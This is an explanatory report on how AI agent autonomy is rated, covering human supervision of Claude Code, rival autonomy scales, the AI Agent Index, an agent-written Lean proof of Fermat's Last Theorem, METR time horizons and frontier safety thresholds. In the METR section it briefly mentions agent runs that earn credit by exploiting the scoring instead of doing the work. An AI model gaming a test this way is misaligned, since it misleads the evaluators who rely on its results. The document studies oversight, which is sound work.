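The same study found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Users moved to automatic approval gradually, over hundreds of sessions. On a scale that counted approvals, the experienced users' agents would appear less supervised, but some of those users were probably watching more closely.

Suppose two people each run an agent for 100 actions. The first approves all 100 without reading them. The second turns on automatic approval, watches the screen and interrupts twice. The permission settings suggest level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the first agent and level 7 for the second, but the second person is more likely to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. Neither person would prevent a deletion that takes less than a second, but someone who read each action carefully before approving it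 could.

Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring humans to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The evidence supports this for people who approve actions without reading them, but Anthropic's data don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if it pauses less often.

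### A million actions, scored by Claude

For other companies' agents, Anthropic could see individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, but not whole sessions. It had Claude score 998,481 of these calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the scores for similar calls.

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
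| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

These examples support rating autonomy and risk separately. An agent that sends reminders unsupervised is more autonomous than one that moves chemicals on instruction, but a mistake with the chemicals would be much worse.

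Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, about 8,000 in the sample. This makes late review less worrying, since people could in principle reverse almost all the rest if they noticed the mistake in time. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, possibly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

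The autonomy scores are weak evidence of how autonomous any one agent is. Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria, so a second rater would have no definition of a 6 to apply. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing actions. Averaging the scores also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal.

Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests, and some of the riskiest actions were probably security evaluations. It also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later, so some agents that seemed unsupervised may have had a human checking their work. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs that involve many actions, such as programming.

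### Later evidence

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when the user controlled execution.

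The number of actions is a useful addition to turn length because it doesn't shrink when the model gets faster. But this study covered only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says a substantial share of use is non-interactive. The data may therefore miss agents that run overnight, which are likely to have the longest supervision latency.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A developer can therefore check the finished code carefully without checking the commands that produced it. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

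The survey relied on developers' self-reports, and its sample was not meant to be representative. Still, their answers fit the latency test. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half wanted limits on what agents could do, a clear view of what agents were doing, or a way to undo it. Limits prevent some harms altogether, a clear view helps people notice mistakes sooner, and reversibility gives people more time to correct mistakes.

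### Does latency belong to the system or its deployment?

Supervision latency depends mostly on the deployment. How quickly a person notices a problem depends on their attention, skill and other work. The time available depends on what the machine is connected to, since a deletion that may not matter in a test database may be permanent in a live one. Only the machine's response time, such as how fast a cutter stops, is clearly a property of the product.

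Even the same software can ask two people for help at different rates. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that uses its user's corrections and rejections to learn how often to ask for help. A rater who looked only at the prototype couldn't say how often a human checks its work. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the amount of autonomy that developers gave their agents varied more by developer than by kind of work.

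Manufacturers can still build in time for a human to respond. A robot maker can limit the speed of the cutter, and a software company can delay every email by ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. A rater can verify these properties of the product without knowing who will use it. Regulation 157, for example, applies to a type of car and specifies what the car must do while the driver is responding. A product's rating could include the time the product allows, but a rater would have to assess the deployment to determine whether users respond within that time.

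Few scales mention time. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto an action but doesn't specify how long. SAE's 2016 edition referred to "an appropriate time" for a takeover. The AI Incident Database's middle level requires a human who can override the system in real time. The LASR levels depend on who performs each function, regardless of how fast the robot works.

Hsu and colleagues go further by rating the deployment. Their tiers distinguish asking a person for approval at the time from notifying them afterwards. The researchers regard the claimed tier as false if the approval logs show that people accept requests by reflex. The tiers set no time limits, but the proposed tests include how long a person takes to regain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime. Two copies of the same agent at a bank could therefore belong at different tiers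 if only one of the teams using them reads the agent's requests.

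## Why do frameworks for AI agents give the same agent different levels?

Some researchers rate AI agents by what the user does, some by the role the AI plays, and others by how much of the work the system can do alone. An agent may therefore be at Level 3 on one scale and Level 4 on another, even when researchers agree on how it behaves. Researchers who use the same scale can also differ if one rates a product while a customer is setting it up and another rates it once it is running.

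### Three scales from 1 to 5

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI* in 2023 to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that they graded autonomy separately from performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). But they also suggested that systems reach higher autonomy levels as they become more capable, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents.

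Feng and colleagues rate the user's role instead of the AI's. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's driving levels to rate how much an agent does without the involvement of its principal, the person or organisation it works for.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the AI does alone |
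|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Tool: automates minor subtasks | A single task |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Consultant: has a substantial role, but only when asked | A range of tasks, with a human ready to take over |
| 3 | Consultant: supplies expertise and preferences | Collaborator: works with the human as an equal | Most tasks, with a human making critical decisions |
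| 4 | Approver: approves actions and removes obstacles | Expert: leads while the human guides | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | Agent: is fully autonomous | All tasks, without oversight |

Suppose an agent drafts a contract and asks a lawyer about the client's preferences along the way. Feng and colleagues would place the agent at Level 3, because the lawyer is acting as a consultant. Morris and colleagues would place it at Level 4, because the AI is leading and the human is guiding it. The two scales also share role names, which adds to the confusion. Morris and colleagues use the names for the AI, with "consultant" at Level 2 and "collaborator" at Level 3. Feng and colleagues use them for the user, with "collaborator" at Level 2 and "consultant" at Level 3.

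Specialists can also disagree about how to convert one scale into another. Staufer and colleagues required products in their index of AI agents to reach at least Level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which is called intermediate autonomy. Staufer and colleagues treated this as equivalent to Level 2 on Feng's scale. Feng helped write the index, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood that scale. But Feng's Level 3 looks like a closer match, because an agent at that level plans and carries out most of the work and consults the user on the rest.

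Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately from other dimensions, including the complexity of an agent's goals and its generality, which ranges from mastering a single task to mastering every kind of mental work. Software that approves card payments could have high autonomy and very low generality, while a chatbot that waits for each instruction could have low autonomy and high generality. With separate scores, a rater has less reason to give an agent a higher autonomy level for doing difficult or varied work.

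### Where other scales conflict

The OECD's autonomy scale, one of four that Lassiter and Bent set out, has four levels based on whether a human can act before the system does. A system has medium autonomy if it acts unless a human stops it, and high autonomy if it acts with no human involvement. An agent that its user can only watch and switch off is at the top of Feng's scale, but it arguably has medium autonomy on the OECD's, because a human can still stop it.

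It isn't always clear which measures are about autonomy. Lassiter and Bent, for example, list a scale for "volition" under goal-directed behaviour. It runs from a system that acts only when prompted to one that sustains its own activity across different situations. Another researcher could reasonably call that a scale of autonomy.

Formal definitions of autonomy show a split much like the one between permission and capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) found that in some definitions autonomy means the absence of human oversight, while in others it means the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment.

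*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires self-improvement for its higher levels. Office software that follows a fixed script is at Level 0, even though it must score at least 0.95 for autonomy on its scripted work. Agents like AutoGPT, an early open-source program that lets a language model work through a task in a loop, are at Level 1 and need a score of only 0.5 on limited tasks. A system must keep improving for at least seven days to reach Level 2. An agent that ran a company's accounts for a year without supervision would stay at Level 1 if it never improved itself.

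Scales also differ in how finely they divide autonomy. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) introduces five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. A rater needs more information about the agent to convert one of these levels into a single number on the older scale. Numbering can also start at different points, so Level 3 is the fourth of five levels on this scale but the third of five on Feng's.

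### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. To show this, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, set of tools and computer. In each case the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, but the agent behaves differently depending on how its developer designed it:

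| Level | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|
| 1 | It suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | It drafts a plan that the user can edit, and the two divide up the work |
| 3 | It does most of the research but asks the user which topics to explore; the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | It shows the user its plan without asking for comments, and stops only for things like a password or a final approval |
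| 5 | It writes the whole report alone while the user watches a log |

The example shows that a capable model can work at any of the five levels, but not that a weak model can. A developer could design a weak agent for Level 5 by removing every approval step, but it might never finish the report. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and say that a less capable agent can still work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

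*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework written for a large company, takes a middle position. It gives each agent one level for what it is technically able to do and another for what the company allows. The allowed level can't be higher than the capability level, but the company can set it lower. A forecasting tool that can only help people make decisions has capability level C2, so its allowed autonomy can be no higher than A2. This combines what is right in both arguments, since greater capability makes more autonomy possible, as Morris and colleagues suggested, but a developer doesn't have to use it.

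### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

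If the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until renewed. Each certificate therefore rates one configuration of the agent. For a product like Claude Code, whose users can turn on automatic approval, a certificate would have to cover the most permissive setting available, so it would reveal little about a cautious user's sessions.

A certificate would also describe how an agent is designed to be used rather than how people actually use it. Feng and colleagues ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users at Level 4, but they leave the question open. If a user approves everything without reading it, an agent with a Level 4 certificate may act just as a Level 5 agent would.

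They also propose a test for assigning the level, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a person helps as a Level 4 user would, by approving or rejecting its actions, and gives more help in each later round until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

However, this test makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% with approvals is at Level 4. If its developer switches to a better model and the agent then completes 85% alone, it moves to Level 5, even though the way it is designed to involve its user hasn't changed. Lowering the pass mark to 60% would also have put the original agent at Level 5.

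Feng and colleagues say that a test should measure how much involvement an agent requests, which would be closer to their definition than measuring how much it needs. A tester who counted requests could give a low level to a capable but cautious agent that asks for help it doesn't need, and a high level to an incapable but overconfident one that doesn't ask for help it needs, as their definition requires. Either test could be useful, but they could give the same agent different levels.

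### The AI Agent Index

The largest published set of ratings on Feng's scale is the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026. It has 45 fields of information about each of 30 agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers divided the fields among themselves by expertise.

The researchers refined their instructions through calibration exercises and resolved the few differences between annotators and reviewers through discussion. They also had an AI model search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. They relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved.

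They sorted the products into three types, which tended to have different levels:

| Type of agent | Products | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise, while a customer designs the agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| Enterprise, once the agent is running | The same 13 | 3 to 5 |

Chat agents usually carry out a set of actions and then wait for the next message. Some browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, give users little chance to intervene after they make a request. This puts them at a higher level on Feng's scale, which is based on what users can do. If a developer removed the controls that let a user redirect an agent, its level would rise even though it was no better at its work.

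Enterprise products let a business build its own agents. An employee, often with suggestions from an AI, decides what starts the agent, what it may do and when it must ask for approval. Once the agent is deployed, a new email or a database change can start it with nobody watching.

HubSpot's Breeze, an enterprise product, is at Levels 1 to 3 during design and Level 5 once deployed. Comet is at Levels 4 to 5. Two raters using the same scale and the same facts could therefore rank the products differently. One who looked at Breeze's design stage would put it below Comet, while one who looked at the deployed agent would put it level with Comet or above it.

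Two other choices affect Breeze's rating. Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily set up. By default, Breeze requires approval for actions, although agents that start automatically can run without it. A rater who used the default settings would probably choose Level 4. Feng's scale also requires a Level 5 agent to have an emergency off switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop Breeze. They could reasonably overlook this, since a missing safety control hardly makes an agent less autonomous. A strict rater, however, could say Breeze doesn't meet the definition of any level.

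Breeze also exposes a gap in the scale. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI. But when a change in a database starts an agent, nobody has made a request. The user might be the employee who designed the agent months earlier and had a large role in planning the work, or the colleague who edited the database and may not know that the agent exists.

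The ranges for each type are only generalisations. ChatGPT Agent belongs to the chat group but is rated Levels 2 to 4 because it can browse websites and act on them. Claude Code is also in that group, and its range of Levels 1 to 4 is so wide that Anthropic's later switch to automatic checks by default may not have changed its rating.

These choices matter to anyone who uses the index to decide which products need closer attention. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports that developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. If the researchers had rated enterprise products at the design stage, some of those 13 might not have been counted.

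### Fermat's Last Theorem on three scales

In August 2026 a team of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents formalised it, which means they rewrote it in a language called Lean so that a computer could check every step.

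According to Anthropic, dozens of agents running its model Claude took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, "working largely autonomously". The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

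In several earlier, failed attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University designed. The platform mapped which theorems depended on which others, and the agents used this map to choose what to prove next.

Anthropic's account doesn't give the run an autonomy level. The ratings below are the author's own illustration.

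| What the rater rates | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successful 11-day run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The whole project, including the failed attempts | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Morris's scale is the easiest to apply to the 11-day run. The AI led the work and a human offered guidance, which is Level 4. Level 4 is also the best fit on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because the agents did all the tasks, but only in the circumstances the platform created. A rater who didn't count the platform as a restriction and thought Peng's comments too slight to count as oversight could choose Level 5.

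Feng's scale is harder to apply because Level 5 combines two conditions. The agent must not need its user's help, and the user must have no way to intervene except by switching it off. The Fermat agents seem to have come close to meeting the first condition, but they clearly failed the second, because Peng sent them instructions. That rules out Level 5. Level 4 fits better, although a rater who saw the instructions as expert advice could choose Level 3.

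If the rater considers the whole project, the human contribution looks larger. When the agents failed, people changed the agents' working conditions. That was a critical decision, which suggests Level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. It also contributed human expertise, which suggests Level 3 on Feng's. Morris's Level 4 allows for a human who gives guidance or performs subtasks, so that rating can stay the same.

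In this example, all three scales rate the 11-day run a 4, but two of them rate the whole project differently. The agreement on the run is partly luck, because a 4 means something different on each scale. The boundary between the run and the project is also unclear, since Anthropic estimates that the failed attempts contributed about 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

A rater could also choose a single agent as the unit. The agents divided the work among themselves and reviewed one another's statements. On the tenth day, one agent gave another a step that was estimated to take weeks, and the second agent finished it in just over two hours. On the last day, one agent reviewed and approved a lemma that another found to be false. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so each of these agents could be at Level 2, working with its users as a collaborator,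 while the team is at Level 4.

None of the three scales clearly accounts for the people who built the platform. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group Peng belongs to, says the Prove2Me platform "made it possible" for Claude to produce the proof. The group has an interest in emphasising its part, but the failed attempts support the claim. In their example, Feng and colleagues hold an agent's tools fixed and vary only the user's role. Under that approach, people who build better tools can make an agent look more autonomous, because it then needs less help.

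The agents also relied on the work of earlier mathematicians. Their proof followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two existing formalisation projects. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads one of those projects, praised the result, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks it shows how much formalisation can now do and teaches us nothing about mathematics. Relying on earlier work doesn't count against a high autonomy rating, because an agent can work alone on a problem that someone else has already solved.

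### Scales for mathematical and scientific results

In 2026, researchers proposed several scales for how much of a result is the AI's work. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) gives five levels for mathematics and machine learning, from Level 0, where the researcher uses no AI, to fully autonomous research loops. At Level 1, "AI as Consultant", the AI writes text or code but doesn't run it or use the results to improve it. "Consultant" is Level 1 on this scale, Level 2 on Morris's and Level 3 on Feng's.

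*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the field should use one autonomy framework instead of several overlapping ones, and adopts six levels based on how much humans intervene. At Level 3, a system chooses and carries out experiments on a question humans have set. At Level 4, it forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad area, and at Level 5 it identifies important problems for itself.

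The Fermat run would probably be at or near the top of the first scale, since the agents worked in a loop for 11 days with little direction. On the second scale, it looks more like Level 3, because humans gave the agents one exact statement to prove. A rater could argue for Level 4 because the agents came up with thousands of intermediate theorems. The run can't reach Level 5, however difficult the problem, because a person chose it.

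Other researchers doubt that one level can describe a result. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, rates how autonomously AI performed each part of the work. Running experiments and deploying the model reached Level 4 out of 5, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at Level 2 and never went above Level 3. The team concluded that rating each task separately was more useful than giving the whole workflow one level. The project's core contributors gave the ratings, so they knew the work in detail but were also judging themselves.

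Mathematical proofs have the same problem. A person may prove most of a theorem and use AI for one decisive lemma, or AI may write most of an argument that depends on a person's correction. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance for research in information theory, warns that calling either result "human-proved" or "AI-proved" would hide how it was produced. It recommends describing the main parts developed with AI and keeping their origin separate from their verification, so that a lemma supplied by AI is still the AI's contribution after a mathematician checks it.

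*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a pure mathematics paper written with the help of the AI system Co-Scientist, includes such a record. For one group of results, the AI suggested directions, and the mathematician supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. For the central definition, the mathematician chose the object to study and the AI helped formalise it. The AI did not produce the plots.

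A similar record for the Fermat proof would show that people set the goal and provided the original proof and the platform, while the agents planned the formalisation, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. It would also show that separate software verified the result. Raters could use the record to work out a level on any of these scales, but they would first have to decide whether to include the platform and the failed attempts in what they were rating.

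## How do tests of frontier models rate autonomy, and why do their results differ?

The Fermat run was a single project, and raters had to judge afterwards how much people had helped. Safety testers avoid some of that difficulty by giving a model many tasks and counting how many it completes without help. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable available at the time.

Tests of frontier models rate what a model can do on its own, not what it is allowed to do or how people use it. The model works in a closed test environment, where it can use its tools freely without anyone approving its actions. A model that scores well could do similar work alone, but a bank that uses it may still require approval for every step. Although these tests all rate capability, testers can get very different scores for the same model, and experts who see the same scores may disagree about how dangerous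 it is.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR starts by timing paid professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, as they attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

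METR then combines the model with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act in a loop. It tunes this agent on a small set of practice tasks, then has it attempt each task in a larger set six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent earned credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

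METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long horizon is therefore compatible with the 45-second median turn that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

A user also learns little from the horizon about one particular task, because an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

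### A worked example

The curve METR fits is a logistic curve, which can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s)

Here t is the time a human needs, H is the 50% horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an invented agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with H = 4 hours and s = 1 fits these results exactly:

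| Time a human needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The agent's horizon is four hours at a 50% success rate, one hour at 80% and under three minutes at 99%. An employer who needs reliable work and a safety tester who worries about a single success could reasonably quote different numbers from this table. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one, because measuring that accurately would require many more very short tasks.

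The 80% horizon can also mislead. Suppose a new version of the agent completes 35% of the 16-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. If all three lengths have equal weight, refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon to about 5.6 hours but lowers the 80% horizon to about 47 minutes, even though the agent has improved. METR (2026) acknowledges this flaw, which arises because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and so can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately.

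Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model failing every two-to-four-hour task, which lowered the whole curve.

### How uncertain are the latest figures?

The uncertainty in these estimates has grown along with the horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model had completed nearly every task in the test.

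METR knows least about its longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. No task takes more than 30 hours (METR, 2026), so the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as long as any task the model attempted. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

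METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly becoming better at the skills AI research requires, and that testers find those skills increasingly difficult to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

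The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The trend barely changes because an error that makes every task look too long affects old and new models alike.

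METR thinks its task times are probably too long, because the contractors it times know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. But METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler counted those failures, the models' time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale can also differ in difficulty, as can the steps between autonomy levels. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a separate analysis of 26 models, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

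### From test results to a threshold

AI companies have to use such evidence to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In their safety frameworks, they set thresholds for capabilities that would be dangerous and commit to strengthening safeguards once a model crosses one. They test each model to see how close it comes to these thresholds.

OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, included a category called "model autonomy". The April 2025 version dropped it. AI self-improvement became a category with its own thresholds, and OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of areas that needed more research. Autonomy still matters in the remaining categories. OpenAI describes two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and one is to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention".

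All three leading companies have thresholds for automating AI research, but they put them in different places:

| Company | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk report of February 2026 | A model that could fully automate the activities needed for research in key fields |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025, "High" level | A model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
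| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025, acceleration level | A model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025, automation level | A model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A model that wrote excellent code but needed people to choose the experiments could cross OpenAI's High threshold and fall short of Anthropic's. The companies would then describe the same model differently even if they agreed about what it could do.

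Tests alone often can't show whether a model has crossed one of these lines. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on its staff's opinions to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, relies instead on a comparison, concluding that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any error in assessing the stronger model would carry over to the weaker one.

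### Sixteen colleagues rate one model

A system card is the technical report that a company publishes with a model. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an internal staff survey, as does its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The survey in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is the most informative because outside reviewers saw the questions and published an account of what happened to the answers.

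Those reviewers, from METR, reported in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6. The survey asked whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, an entry-level researcher at the company, given three months of modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

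Five of the 16 chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five, and the result changed:

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Any other answer | 5 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question | 0 | 1 |

This is the clearest available evidence that experts disagree about how autonomous one frontier model is. All 16 worked at the company that built it, yet for any two picked at random, there was only a 54% chance that both had first answered "unlikely" or that both had first answered something else. The 11 who agreed make up 69% of the group, barely above the 65% that Aiken required for a consistent rating from members of the public.

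Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The disagreement was therefore partly about what the question meant and partly about the model, though Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in each group. One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to the company's claim that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

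The follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. It would have found anyone who had imagined too easy a threshold, but would have missed anyone among the other 11 who had imagined too hard a threshold. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

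The near-unanimous final result may also hide much disagreement. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have answered "unlikely". The table would look the same if all 15 had put the chance at 40%, and few people would find a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months reassuring. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

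The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that the employees could answer accurately, because its earlier experiments had shown that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their own work.

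METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though METR says the company removed nothing. METR also criticises the main evidence so heavily that the review doesn't read as if Anthropic softened it.

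METR's other objection was to the threshold itself. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people set the overall direction, it wouldn't have replaced the researchers, but progress could still become much faster. That concern looks stronger now than it did in the spring. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A company in that position might have crossed a threshold based on speed well before crossing one based on replacing people.

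### Scaffold and elicitation

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and much of it consists of giving the model enough computing power. An agent uses tokens, or short pieces of text, as it reads, reasons and acts, and testers usually cap how many it can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied the effect of raising this cap.

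AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's 80% horizon on short cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. Two laboratories could therefore report horizons that differ sixfold for the same model on the same tasks without either making a mistake. For the best models at the time, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

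A low token cap affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs. No model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A small budget therefore limits the measured time horizon, whatever the model can do. It also distorts comparisons between models, since newer ones gain more from extra tokens.

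More computing power doesn't always help. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens are most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

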